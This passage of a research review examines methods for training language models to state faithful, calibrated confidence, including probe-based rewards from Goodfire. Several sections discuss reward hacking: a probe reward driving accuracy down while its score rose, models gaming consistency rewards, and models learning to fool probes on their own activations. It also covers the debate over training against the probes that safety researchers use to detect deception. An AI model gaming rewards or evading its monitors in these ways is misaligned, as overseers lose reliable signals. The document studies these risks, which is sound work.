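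*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), published in November, is a broader comparison. It covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, answering 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges in words, and finally stated percentages. Some stated percentages were below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options.

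This comparison measures calibration, so it is only indirect evidence about faithfulness. It shows that the probabilities contain information about likely errors that is lost in the models' wording. The loss is less clear when models write their own answers. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges had a calibration error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for average token probabilities.

A hedge that is faithful for one reader can mislead another. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of several languages what range of probabilities each hedge conveyed. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less confident.

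### Fine-tuning on hedged samples

The simplest way to train for faithfulness is to fine-tune a model on its own answers with the right hedge added to each. For *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They compared each answer with the other nine and chose a hedge according to the share that didn't contradict it. A share between 55% and 70% became "likely", for example, and anything above 90% became "certain". A second model worked the hedge into the sentence, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the hedged answers.

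Suppose the ten answers about the woman's birth are 1851 seven times, 1852 twice and 1853 once. Each "1851" agrees with six of the other nine answers, or 67%, so it becomes "It is likely that she was born in 1851." All ten answers go into the training data, with no need to know when she was actually born. Seven of the ten examples still name 1851, so ordinary imitation training keeps the model's answers in the same proportions and adds only the hedges.

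Training raised the faithfulness of OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, from 0.52 to 0.78 on new PopQA questions. Faithfulness reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. These scores are only slightly better than the 0.75 a model would get by always expressing 50% confidence, but the trained model varied its hedges from "impossible" to "certain".

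Some of those hedges are odd. In the example, "1853" agrees with none of the other answers, so the training target is "It is impossible that she was born in 1853." On PopQA, 54% of the trained model's responses called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible". Low agreement shows only that the model is guessing, and a guess can be right. "This is a guess" would be more natural and more accurate.

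### From entropy to a target probability

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the spread of answers, but converts it into a chance of error before training the model on it. The method has three stages.

First, they sample several answers to each question and use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They put the similarity between every pair of answers into a matrix and scale it so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The spread is the von Neumann entropy

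$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0. If ten answers have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 0.1 and the entropy is 2.30. If seven answers share one meaning and the other three share an unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is 0.61.

Because similarity is a matter of degree, paraphrases add little to the entropy. But contradictory answers that look alike may also add little. If the embedding model gave "1851" and "1852" a similarity of 0.8, a sample with seven of one and three of the other would have an entropy of only 0.28.

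The second stage is Platt scaling, a standard way to turn a score into a probability:

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A H + B)}}$$

Here $u$ is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and $A$ and $B$ are the constants that minimize log loss on a separate set of graded answers. If $A$ were 3 and $B$ were −2, an entropy of 0 would become a 12% chance of error, 0.61 would become 46%, and 2.30 would become 99%. The formula keeps questions in the same order, and two questions with the same entropy always get the same target.

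In the third stage, the model sees a question and the answer it gave earlier, writes a sentence or two about why the answer might be right or wrong, and states its uncertainty $\hat u$. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\; |\hat u - u|)$$

so any figure within five percentage points of the target earns the maximum of 0.95. An absolute difference was a bad penalty when the outcome was 1 or 0, because it pushed confidence to the extremes. It doesn't do so here, because the target is itself a probability. The answers are also fixed in advance, so the model can't earn more by writing nonsense and stating that it is wrong.

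The training uses correctness labels only to fit the two constants, $A$ and $B$. GPT-4o-mini produced these labels by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, and Jenane and colleagues used the same kind of labels to test the trained model. Fitting two constants normally takes far fewer graded answers than training a model, so most of the 18,000 training questions would not have needed reference answers.

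They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then tested it on 2,000 other questions from these sets and on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a Brier score reward, which, unlike their method, needs a grade for every answer.

| Method | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | Word problems: ECE | Word problems: AUROC |
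|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| No training, with written reflection | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier score reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The two trained models separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, which is impressive for the entropy-based reward because it never used a grade for an individual training answer. The model trained with that reward did better on the overall level of confidence. In theory, the Brier score should also lead to good calibration on the kind of questions used in training, so the calibration error of 0.16 with that reward suggests that training had not yet reached the best policy. One possible reason is that a grade of 1 or 0 is a noisier target than a smooth probability.

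The very low error on word problems is harder to explain. The method doesn't guarantee that constants fitted on one kind of question will give the right level on another, and the result comes from one model on one new dataset, so it may be partly luck.

After training on the entropy-based targets, the model's stated uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.67 with them. Training with the Brier score reward instead gave a correlation of 0.52 with the same targets, up from 0.17 for the untrained model with reflection, even though that reward didn't involve the spread of answers. The 2026 study of ten models found a similar shift.

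### Rewarding faithful confidence

Jenane and colleagues measure the spread in a separate step before training. Liu and colleagues (2026) measure it during reinforcement learning, using the group of responses that the algorithm already samples for each question. The model writes a confidence figure after every sentence, and the main part of the reward depends on how closely these figures match the agreement among its responses.

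Their addition, which they call reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), also has the model predict how faithful its figures are. If $F$ is the fraction of sentences whose confidence is close enough to the measured agreement, and $\hat F$ is the model's prediction of that fraction, the quality of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

The algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of a response's learning signal by $1 + Z$ only when the response is more faithful than the group's average. Suppose three of the four sentences in such a response have faithful figures, so $F$ is 0.75. A prediction of 0.9 then multiplies that part by 1.98, and a prediction of 0.1 by 1.58.

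They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. Scores are averages, and faithfulness is the corrected version of the score.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Same, reinforcement learning without $Z$ | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Same, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
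| Same, reinforcement learning without $Z$ | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Same, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Both small models scored well above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given only instructions and scored 0.70. When the researchers applied Eikema and colleagues' method to Qwen3-8B, faithfulness reached 0.67 but accuracy fell to 38%, so that method doesn't always preserve a model's answers.

The last column measures how well agreement among answers predicts whether they are right. For Llama, adding $Z$ made the stated figures match the agreement more closely, but the agreement became a worse predictor of whether the answers were right.

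RLMF still needs answer keys, because its reward also includes terms for correctness and calibration. Besides protecting accuracy, these terms probably discourage the model from gaming the reward. A model rewarded only for matching the spread of its current answers could get the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time and stating 100% confidence. Eikema and colleagues and Jenane and colleagues avoid this by sampling from the original model, whose answers can't change during training.

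### Open questions and steady errors

The strongest case for training on answer spread is that it might extend to questions nobody can grade yet, such as economic forecasts. A developer could sample answers to such questions and build targets the same way as for trivia. But so far the evidence comes from questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to check whether the reported confidence is useful.

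Embedding entropy may count variety among correct answers as uncertainty, as with CalibratedMath's questions that have many right answers. Comparing answers for contradictions avoids this problem in some cases. Yona and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions from their tests.

The main objection is that a model that accurately reports the spread of its answers still sounds certain of a wrong answer if it gives that answer every time. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions the same way every time it is asked, and gets 900 of them right. Platt scaling can lower its confidence from 100% to about 90%, which is right on average, but the wrong answers still get the same confidence as the right ones. Training the model on whether its answers are correct can do better if anything in the questions or the model's activations distinguishes the 100 errors.

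Eikema and colleagues accept that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. The untrained models already sounded sure of these wrong answers, so the training doesn't add the overconfidence, but it may make the errors more harmful. Once a model hedges its unstable answers, readers have good reason to trust the ones it doesn't hedge, including the wrong answers it gives consistently.

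Tan and colleagues found that such errors persist in larger models. In some cases, though, a model's activations may indicate uncertainty even when its answers don't. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had sampled answers to a mathematics question that agreed on a wrong result, but its activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

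## Rewarding a model with probes of its internal state

If a model's activations can reveal doubt that its answers don't show, developers could base its reward on a probe that reads those activations. According to one proposal, a model's expressions of uncertainty must come from its internal states in this way.

The most direct test so far comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (*Features as Rewards*, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's open 12-billion-parameter chat model, to correct or withdraw its own false claims. They report a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of that reduction depends on keeping the probes running while the model writes.

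### Finding the false claims

A long answer can be right about some things and wrong about others, so the method works on single claims. Prasad and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. They had Gemma write four answers to each prompt and instructed it to include plenty of checkable detail. The answers averaged 65 claims each.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then labeled the claims. It picked out names, dates, citations and other checkable statements, searched the web, and judged whether the evidence supported each one. It checked every claim twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% unsupported and 12% undecided. Unsupported claims count as false in the results.

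The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. The localization probe finds where claims begin and end by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the one before it. The classification probe uses the activations across a whole claim to estimate the probability that the claim is false. For example, in an answer about Grace Kelly, Gemma wrote that she had staged plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor". The localization probe should mark this as a claim, and the classification probe should rate it as probably false, because there was no such estate.

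The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims whose boundaries Gemini had marked, and Prasad and colleagues also report that it was well calibrated. Ahdritz and colleagues had earlier used probes to detect a model's ignorance about single tokens, but hadn't used the readings to train the model.

### Maintain, retract or correct

When the classification probe gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, a program shows Gemma the answer, presented as a student's work, and asks it to respond to the flagged claim. Gemma can maintain the claim, retract it by admitting it isn't sure, or correct it by giving a different fact.

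When the trained model retracts a claim, it expresses doubt about that claim. For example, after citing a 2018 paper by Kim and others that doesn't exist, the model added that it wasn't familiar with the paper and that the reader should double-check the citation. Correcting a claim takes knowledge as well as doubt, as when the model wrote in another answer that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion, then changed the number to seven.

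Before training, Gemma was bad at choosing between these responses. The table shows what it did with the 1.1 million false claims, according to Gemini's grades.

| Response to a false claim | How often Gemma chose it | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 39.5% | Never |
| Correct | 47.7% | 14.7% |
| Retract | 12.8% | 69.4% |

Gemma tried to correct its errors almost four times as often as it retracted them, although it seldom knew the right fact.

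### How the reward works

Two more probes supply the reward. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one. The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing. The probes were trained on Gemini's grades of about 490,000 corrections and 140,000 retractions, and each had an AUROC of 0.88. During reinforcement learning, they score each new response without looking up any facts.

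The original Gemma also checks each response for qualities that the probes don't measure. An unreadable or badly formatted response earns −0.2, and a vague one earns 0. Maintaining the claim also earns 0. If $c$ is the correction probe's estimate and $r$ is the retraction probe's, the other responses earn roughly

$$R_{\text{correct}} = c, \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(r - \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is an adjustment that starts at zero. Suppose a retraction has an estimated 90% chance of success. It earns 0.585, so a correction pays better only if the probe gives it more than a 58.5% chance of being right. The model therefore earns the most by correcting what it knows and retracting what it doesn't.

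Retractions are easier to learn, so the researchers used $\lambda$ to keep them from taking over. After each step, the program changes it by

$$\Delta\lambda = 0.2\,(\hat\rho - 0.4)$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the share of retractions among the valid responses. If that share is 60%, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04, and the retraction in the example earns 0.559 instead of 0.585. This pushes the model toward three corrections for every two retractions, whatever it knows. A model that knew the right fact for only one in five of its errors would still feel that pressure, so the rule partly works against honest doubt.

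### Why the probes read a frozen copy

The model in training writes a response, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the reward probes score the copy's activations rather than those of the model in training. Because the copy is frozen, the same text always gets the same score, and the researchers always use the probes on the network they fitted them to.

A model rewarded by a probe on its own activations can learn to change those activations instead of its behavior, and the probe then no longer measures anything useful. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, the model being trained can change the reward only by changing its text. The training algorithm also treats the score as a plain number and never calculates which change in the activations would raise it.

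*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also describes rewarding models that work with retrieved documents, using signals from their attention layers, which control how information moves between tokens. It keeps the scoring component frozen so that its calibration doesn't shift as the models change.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma for 360 steps and tested it on 999 new prompts, with Gemini again finding and checking the claims.

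| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Same, with its responses inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| Same, after subtracting the errors those responses resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the first 10% comes from a change in what the model writes by itself. This change occurred even though the reward applied only to responses to flagged claims, not to the original answers. Learning to deal with doubtful claims seems to have made the model write slightly fewer of them.

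The 35% comes from inserting each correction or retraction directly after the flagged claim and letting the model continue from there. An early correction can prevent later errors that build on the first. The inserted text may also serve as an example that makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer.

The final 13% counts the errors that the responses deal with, minus the damage they do. If $G$ is the number of false claims, $C$ is the number that the probes catch, $s$ is the share of those that the model fixes or properly retracts, and $W$ is the number of true claims that it wrongly withdraws or changes, the net number is

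$$G - Cs + W = 9.6 - 5.4 \times 0.58 + 0.9 \approx 7.4$$

The model fixed 22% of the errors that the probes caught and retracted 36%. Many of the "removed" errors are therefore still in the text, with a warning after them.

A good part of the reduction came without reinforcement learning. The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and its own responses inserted, made about 31% fewer false claims. The other 27 points came from training and a final selection step, in which the reward probes help pick the best of 32 candidate responses. Training accounts for most of those points, since the trained model achieved a reduction of about 57% with a single response.

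### When a warning is wrong

In use, the probes caught fewer errors than an AUROC of 0.94 might suggest. With single responses inserted into the text, 85% of the claims they flagged were false (their precision), but they caught only 56% of the false claims (their recall). The localization probe now had to find the claims without Gemini's help, and both probes were applied to the trained model instead of the original. Recall also depends on the 70% cut-off, since a lower one would catch more false claims but also flag more true ones.

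Before training, Gemma maintained about 37% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, but after training it maintained almost none of them. Maintaining a claim earned no reward even if the claim was true, so the model learned to respond to flags without learning to judge whether they were right.

Some retractions also go too far. In an answer about the US Supreme Court case *Eisner v. Macomber*, the model invented a businessman named Sigmund Eisner. It correctly retracted this claim but added that the case itself didn't seem to exist. In about 3% of answers, an excessive retraction near the beginning disrupted the rest. After one such retraction, the model alternated between describing the case the user had asked about and stating that it knew of no such case.

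### Checks for side effects

A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims. The trained model on its own made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so this can't explain the 10% improvement. With responses inserted, it made 59.1, but the share of claims that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%, so most of that improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

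This check matters because other rewards for factual accuracy have gone wrong in similar ways. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found filler claims in about two fifths of the long responses from each method that produced them, and one method's reward rose with the number of filler claims. Another method's reward favored short answers. Counting claims wouldn't reveal a switch from informative claims to trivial ones, but Prasad and colleagues also had Gemini compare 999 pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time, so the comparison showed no sign of a loss in quality.

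Nine of ten standard benchmark scores changed by at most one point, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Training also changed the model's next-token probabilities somewhat more within false claims than within true ones, as the researchers had hoped, though the difference varied a lot between answers.

### Probes compared with the model's own words

If the activations contain information that the model doesn't use when it writes, the probes should evaluate corrections better than the model does when asked. Prasad and colleagues tested this on the original Gemma. They sampled 256 responses to each flagged claim and used a majority vote to decide whether to correct, retract or maintain the claim. They then picked the best response of that kind, using the probes in one version and Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 in the other.

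| How the response was picked | Errors fixed or properly retracted |
|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 17.1% |
| Best of 256 by Gemma's own ratings | 21.8% |
| Best of 256 by the probes | 34.5% |

In an earlier version of the project, the researchers had used Gemma's ratings as the reward for training, and the model's hallucinations increased.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison, however, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma had only a prompt. Kapoor and colleagues found that models get much better at judging answers after fine-tuning on graded examples, so a fine-tuned Gemma might have closed much of the gap. The result shows that the activations contained useful information, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't learn to express that information in words.

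The gap can also be much narrower. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probabilities stated by a model that forecasts events. The two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093.

Goodfire's companion article, *Features as Rewards*, offers three guesses about why a model might fail to use the information in its activations. Models need to be able to make things up because they also write fiction, so they may not treat a question as a request only for facts. Their earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. The parts of the network that check facts may also have little influence on the parts that write the answer.

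A developer can also use a probe to train stated confidence directly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) calibrates a probe on a reasoning model's activations and fine-tunes the model to write the probe's score as its confidence. The probe produces these scores before training starts, and users don't need it afterward. Most readers want a figure such as "70% sure" next to an answer, and this method comes closer to that than Goodfire's does. It uses only supervised fine-tuning.

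### The truth still comes from outside

Goodfire's method relies on outside information about what is true as well as on the model's internal states. It used Gemini's labels, based on web searches, to establish which patterns of activations go with false claims, and Gemini's grades to train the reward probes. The reward for each new response then comes from the activations.

If Gemini makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, the probes will learn it. The final test wouldn't reveal this, because Gemini graded the test too. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should catch common errors but not rare ones.

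The probes' main benefit is extending expensive labels cheaply to new text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Having Gemini grade the same 9.8 million responses would have cost at least $344,000 in web-search fees, about 90 times as much. Including the labels used to train the probes, which would have cost roughly $58,000 at the same fee per request, the saving for a single run is closer to sixfold. The saving grows if developers reuse the probes.

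Fine-tuning on the labeled data instead took less compute but didn't work well. Training on the correction probe's data for 1,000 to 3,000 steps raised the share of errors that Gemma fixed by only two to four percentage points.

It is less clear how well the probes would work on new subjects. The test prompts covered biography, medicine, law and citations, all of which were also in the training data. Cohen and colleagues' results and the findings cited in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) both suggest that probes transfer only between similar tasks, so a developer can't assume that a probe trained on checkable biographies would work on economic forecasts.

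### The dispute over training against probes

Some AI safety researchers object to this kind of training even if it reduces hallucinations. They want to use probes and similar tools to check finished models for problems such as deception. A test is most trustworthy if the model has never trained on it, and critics fear that optimizing against a probe will make its readings unreliable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "the most forbidden technique". Critics also worry that developers will adopt it as soon as it improves a visible score, without checking whether it has damaged the tools they rely on for safety.

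Other safety researchers think the field should find out how serious the problem is before ruling out the method. All training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and making one probe unreliable may leave other probes and tools usable. Some are more concerned about designs that keep refitting the probe during training, because this trains the model against any probe that could read the property.

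In the 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail. He defends it by pointing to the frozen copy and to a test of whether the probes still worked after training. For that test, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 responses from the trained model. The share of caught errors that ended in a fix or a proper retraction was 55.5% when the probes ran on the original model's activations and 55.3% when they ran on the trained model's. McGrath also suggests using one set of tools for training and a different, more thorough set for testing.

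The test is good evidence that the probes' rankings held up through this training run. It doesn't show that their probabilities stayed calibrated, or that the rankings would hold up through much longer training. In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath said that too much training made the model incoherent, so the team stopped. He had not seen the probe's signal break down before that point. He also said that developers shouldn't yet use the technique on their most advanced models. His colleague Dan Balsam advised against using it to make models less deceptive.

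Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a result by Fel and colleagues that agrees with Goodfire's. They found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its output is used in training, provided that the algorithm doesn't calculate how to change the activations to raise that output. But a probe can lose accuracy even when it plays no part in training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model was trained with an ordinary reward for coding, and the score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted to each new version of the model, its score fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from using an outdated probe.

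The position at which a probe is applied may explain some of the difference. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes fitted to base models still worked on later versions when applied to the tokens of a text, but worked less well when applied at the point where the model forms its answer. Goodfire's probes are applied to the tokens of claims and corrections that the model has already written, where probes may be more likely to keep working as the model changes.

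### A reward that made performance collapse

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small study by two Stanford students, shows how badly a probe can work as a reward. The study used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right. Using the probe only to choose among 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

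They then made the probe's score the only reward. The probe read a reference copy of the model, which they reloaded from the latest version every round, whereas Goodfire kept its copy frozen. Accuracy fell from 57% to 32% in a run that started from a model already trained for correctness, and from 29% to 7% in a run that started from an earlier version of the model. The probe's average score rose to 0.99 in both runs.

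Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the collapse to the probe having partly learned style instead of arithmetic, since correct solutions in its training data tended to have a certain step-by-step style. A frozen copy might not have prevented this, because the same style could have scored well there too. Their model was also much smaller than Gemma and their probe simpler, and they didn't test these differences separately.

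There was no collapse in two runs that also used a program to check the arithmetic. In the first, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the result of the check, so a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. In the second, the check remained the reward, and the probe only selected which half of the responses the model learned from. Accuracy was 61% in the first run and 60% in the second, compared with 58% for ordinary training on correctness, and the differences could be due to chance.

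Goodfire's reward has no such check on the truth, because the original Gemma scores responses only on whether they are readable, specific and of the right kind. Its success therefore probably depends heavily on the quality of the probes. McGrath said in the interview that experiments by the research group FAR AI also suggest that probe quality is crucial. Developers can still guard against a collapse by having a model with web search check a sample of responses during training, which costs far less than checking them all.

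## What ten models learned when trained to predict their own accuracy

When training on graded answers improves a model's confidence estimates, the model may have learned to detect how firmly it favors an answer, or it may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy and found that the models' confidence tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training questions. On other questions, it mostly tracked how consistently the model answered, whether the answer was right or wrong.

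### The experiment

The ten open models came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and had about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers compressed them all to 4-bit precision to fit on one chip. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. There were about 12,000 questions on academic subjects (from MMLU-Pro), 120,000 on medicine and 120,000 on arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, which made five datasets.

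Yax and colleagues split each dataset by topic, so the medical training set had no questions on ophthalmology, physiology or skin, which were kept for the test. The academic test topics were computer science, history and philosophy. In arithmetic, the test set was multiplication by a single digit, such as 48,213 × 7, while the training set included harder multiplication and all the addition and subtraction. The arithmetic topics were therefore much more alike than those in the other datasets.

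The training resembled the P(IK) experiments of 2022. A probe at the end of the network estimated the model's accuracy on a question before the model answered it, and LoRA adapters let training change the network's features too. The target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so training it didn't change the answers whose accuracy it learned to predict.

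### Accuracy and consistency

With multiple choice, one pass through the network gives the model's probability for every option, so there is no need to sample answers. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option:

$$\text{Acc} = p(\text{correct option} \mid \text{question, options})$$

Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which option is correct:

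$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option.

Suppose a model answering a four-option question puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 and $\log 4$ is 1.386, so its consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88. If the 97% option were correct, accuracy would be 0.97 and consistency would still be 0.88.

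A model can predict its accuracy fairly well from consistency alone. On 100 questions, it might put 97% on one option and 1% on each of the other three, with the favored option correct for 80 of them. Its average accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. If it can't distinguish the 20 it gets wrong from the rest, predicting 0.78 for all 100 minimizes its squared error. On questions where it spreads its probability evenly over the four options, the best prediction is 0.25. As with training on answer spread, the model's confidence would be fairly good overall but wouldn't separate its most consistent errors from its most consistent correct answers.

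### Medicine and arithmetic

Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages were almost unrelated to accuracy on the test topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had risen for every model and dataset. Some of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written percentage.

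Qwen3.5-9B's results differed between medicine and arithmetic, which this average does not show. On the medical test topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident on questions where its accuracy was close to zero, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance level. We would expect this from a model that relied on consistency. The opposite was true in arithmetic, where the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

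In the medical results, the model's confidence may have contained some information about correctness that its consistency lacked. That depends on how closely consistency and accuracy were correlated. The two reported correlations allow any value from 0.56 to 0.96, and confidence would have added information at any value below about 0.86.

The arithmetic result is also surprising because Qwen3.5-9B had low confidence even on many questions that it answered consistently but wrongly. Its average accuracy on the arithmetic test was only 45%. Yax and colleagues think it had learned how well it does on each kind of sum. That's plausible, because the larger number in a question could have two to five digits, and longer numbers are usually harder. But training might also have taught the model some arithmetic, since a target near 1 or near 0 is a clue to which option is correct. The experiment doesn't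 distinguish between these explanations.

### Tests on other datasets

The researchers then tested every trained model on all five datasets. They also repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The network forms its probabilities for the next token at its end, so a probe there might pick up consistency simply because the network is about to produce an answer. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the ten models. A positive number means confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

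| Training and test questions | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Trained on arithmetic, tested on academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Trained on academic subjects or medicine, tested on all datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

When the probe was at the end, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on other subjects. Their success on arithmetic therefore didn't come from a general ability to recognize errors. The predictions of models trained on other subjects tracked consistency on every subject, including arithmetic, so training on just any subject doesn't enable a model to judge its accuracy on arithmetic.

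When the probe was in the middle of the network, confidence was still more strongly related to consistency than to accuracy, which is good evidence against a simple leak from the output. In arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency almost disappeared. Yax and colleagues suggest that tracking accuracy needs information from the later layers. A simpler possibility is that the middle probe had only half the network's layers to work with. Its confidence also tracked accuracy less well overall, with an average correlation of 0.55 instead of 0.73.

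### Distance from the training questions

To study single questions, the researchers used an embedding model to measure how far each test question was in meaning, on average, from its 100 nearest training questions. They then compared two gaps:

$$\Delta e = |\text{Acc} - \text{confidence}| - |\text{Con} - \text{confidence}|$$

$\Delta e$ is negative when confidence is closer to accuracy and positive when it is closer to consistency. For the model that puts 97% on a wrong option and predicts an accuracy of 0.78, $\Delta e$ is 0.77 − 0.10 = 0.67. Across the test questions, $\Delta e$ rose with distance from the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49, but only 0.07 with the middle probe.

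Distance is therefore associated with which signal dominates, but it explains only part of the variation. Arithmetic also supplied 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions and had the most similar training and test questions of any subject. The measure can also count a model as tracking accuracy when it has only detected its own inconsistency. If a model guesses evenly among four options, its accuracy is 0.25 and its consistency is 0, so a prediction of 25% matches its accuracy even if the prediction is based only on that inconsistency.

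### Which signal came first

The correlation between confidence and consistency rose early in training and then stayed about the same. At that early stage, the confidence of models trained on academic subjects or medicine followed consistency more than accuracy, on both training and test questions. With more training, their confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test topics. The models had apparently memorized how well they did on particular questions. In arithmetic, confidence followed consistency more than accuracy only very briefly, and soon followed accuracy on the test questions as well.

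Developers who check a model's confidence on questions close to its training data may conclude that it can recognize its firm errors when it has only learned how well it performs on that kind of question.

### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as a first-person form of metacognition, or knowledge about one's own knowledge, because the model detects how concentrated its own beliefs are, which it can do for any question. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer could also learn from past results which topics a model is good at. This knowledge transfers poorly to other topics, just as you can't infer much about someone's taste in food from their taste in films. The names only describe the signals, and it would take a separate test to show whether a model has better access to its own consistency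 than an outsider does.

Other experiments also suggest that the consistency signal is general and easy to train. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compares Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options, measured in a separate pass. The two already matched better than chance before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning brought them closer. Training the model only to choose between answering and delegating also improved the match, even though this training included no confidence figures. Similarly, when Jenane and colleagues trained a model with a Brier score reward, its stated uncertainty moved closer to the spread of its answers, although they did not reward that match.

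Probes in larger models show a similar contrast between general and local signals. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used trivia questions to train probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether a model would answer correctly before it answered. They also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. Predictors that used only the text of the question did slightly better on trivia but much worse on the other factual questions. None of the methods worked well on school math word problems. The general signal could be consistency, but the study didn't test that.

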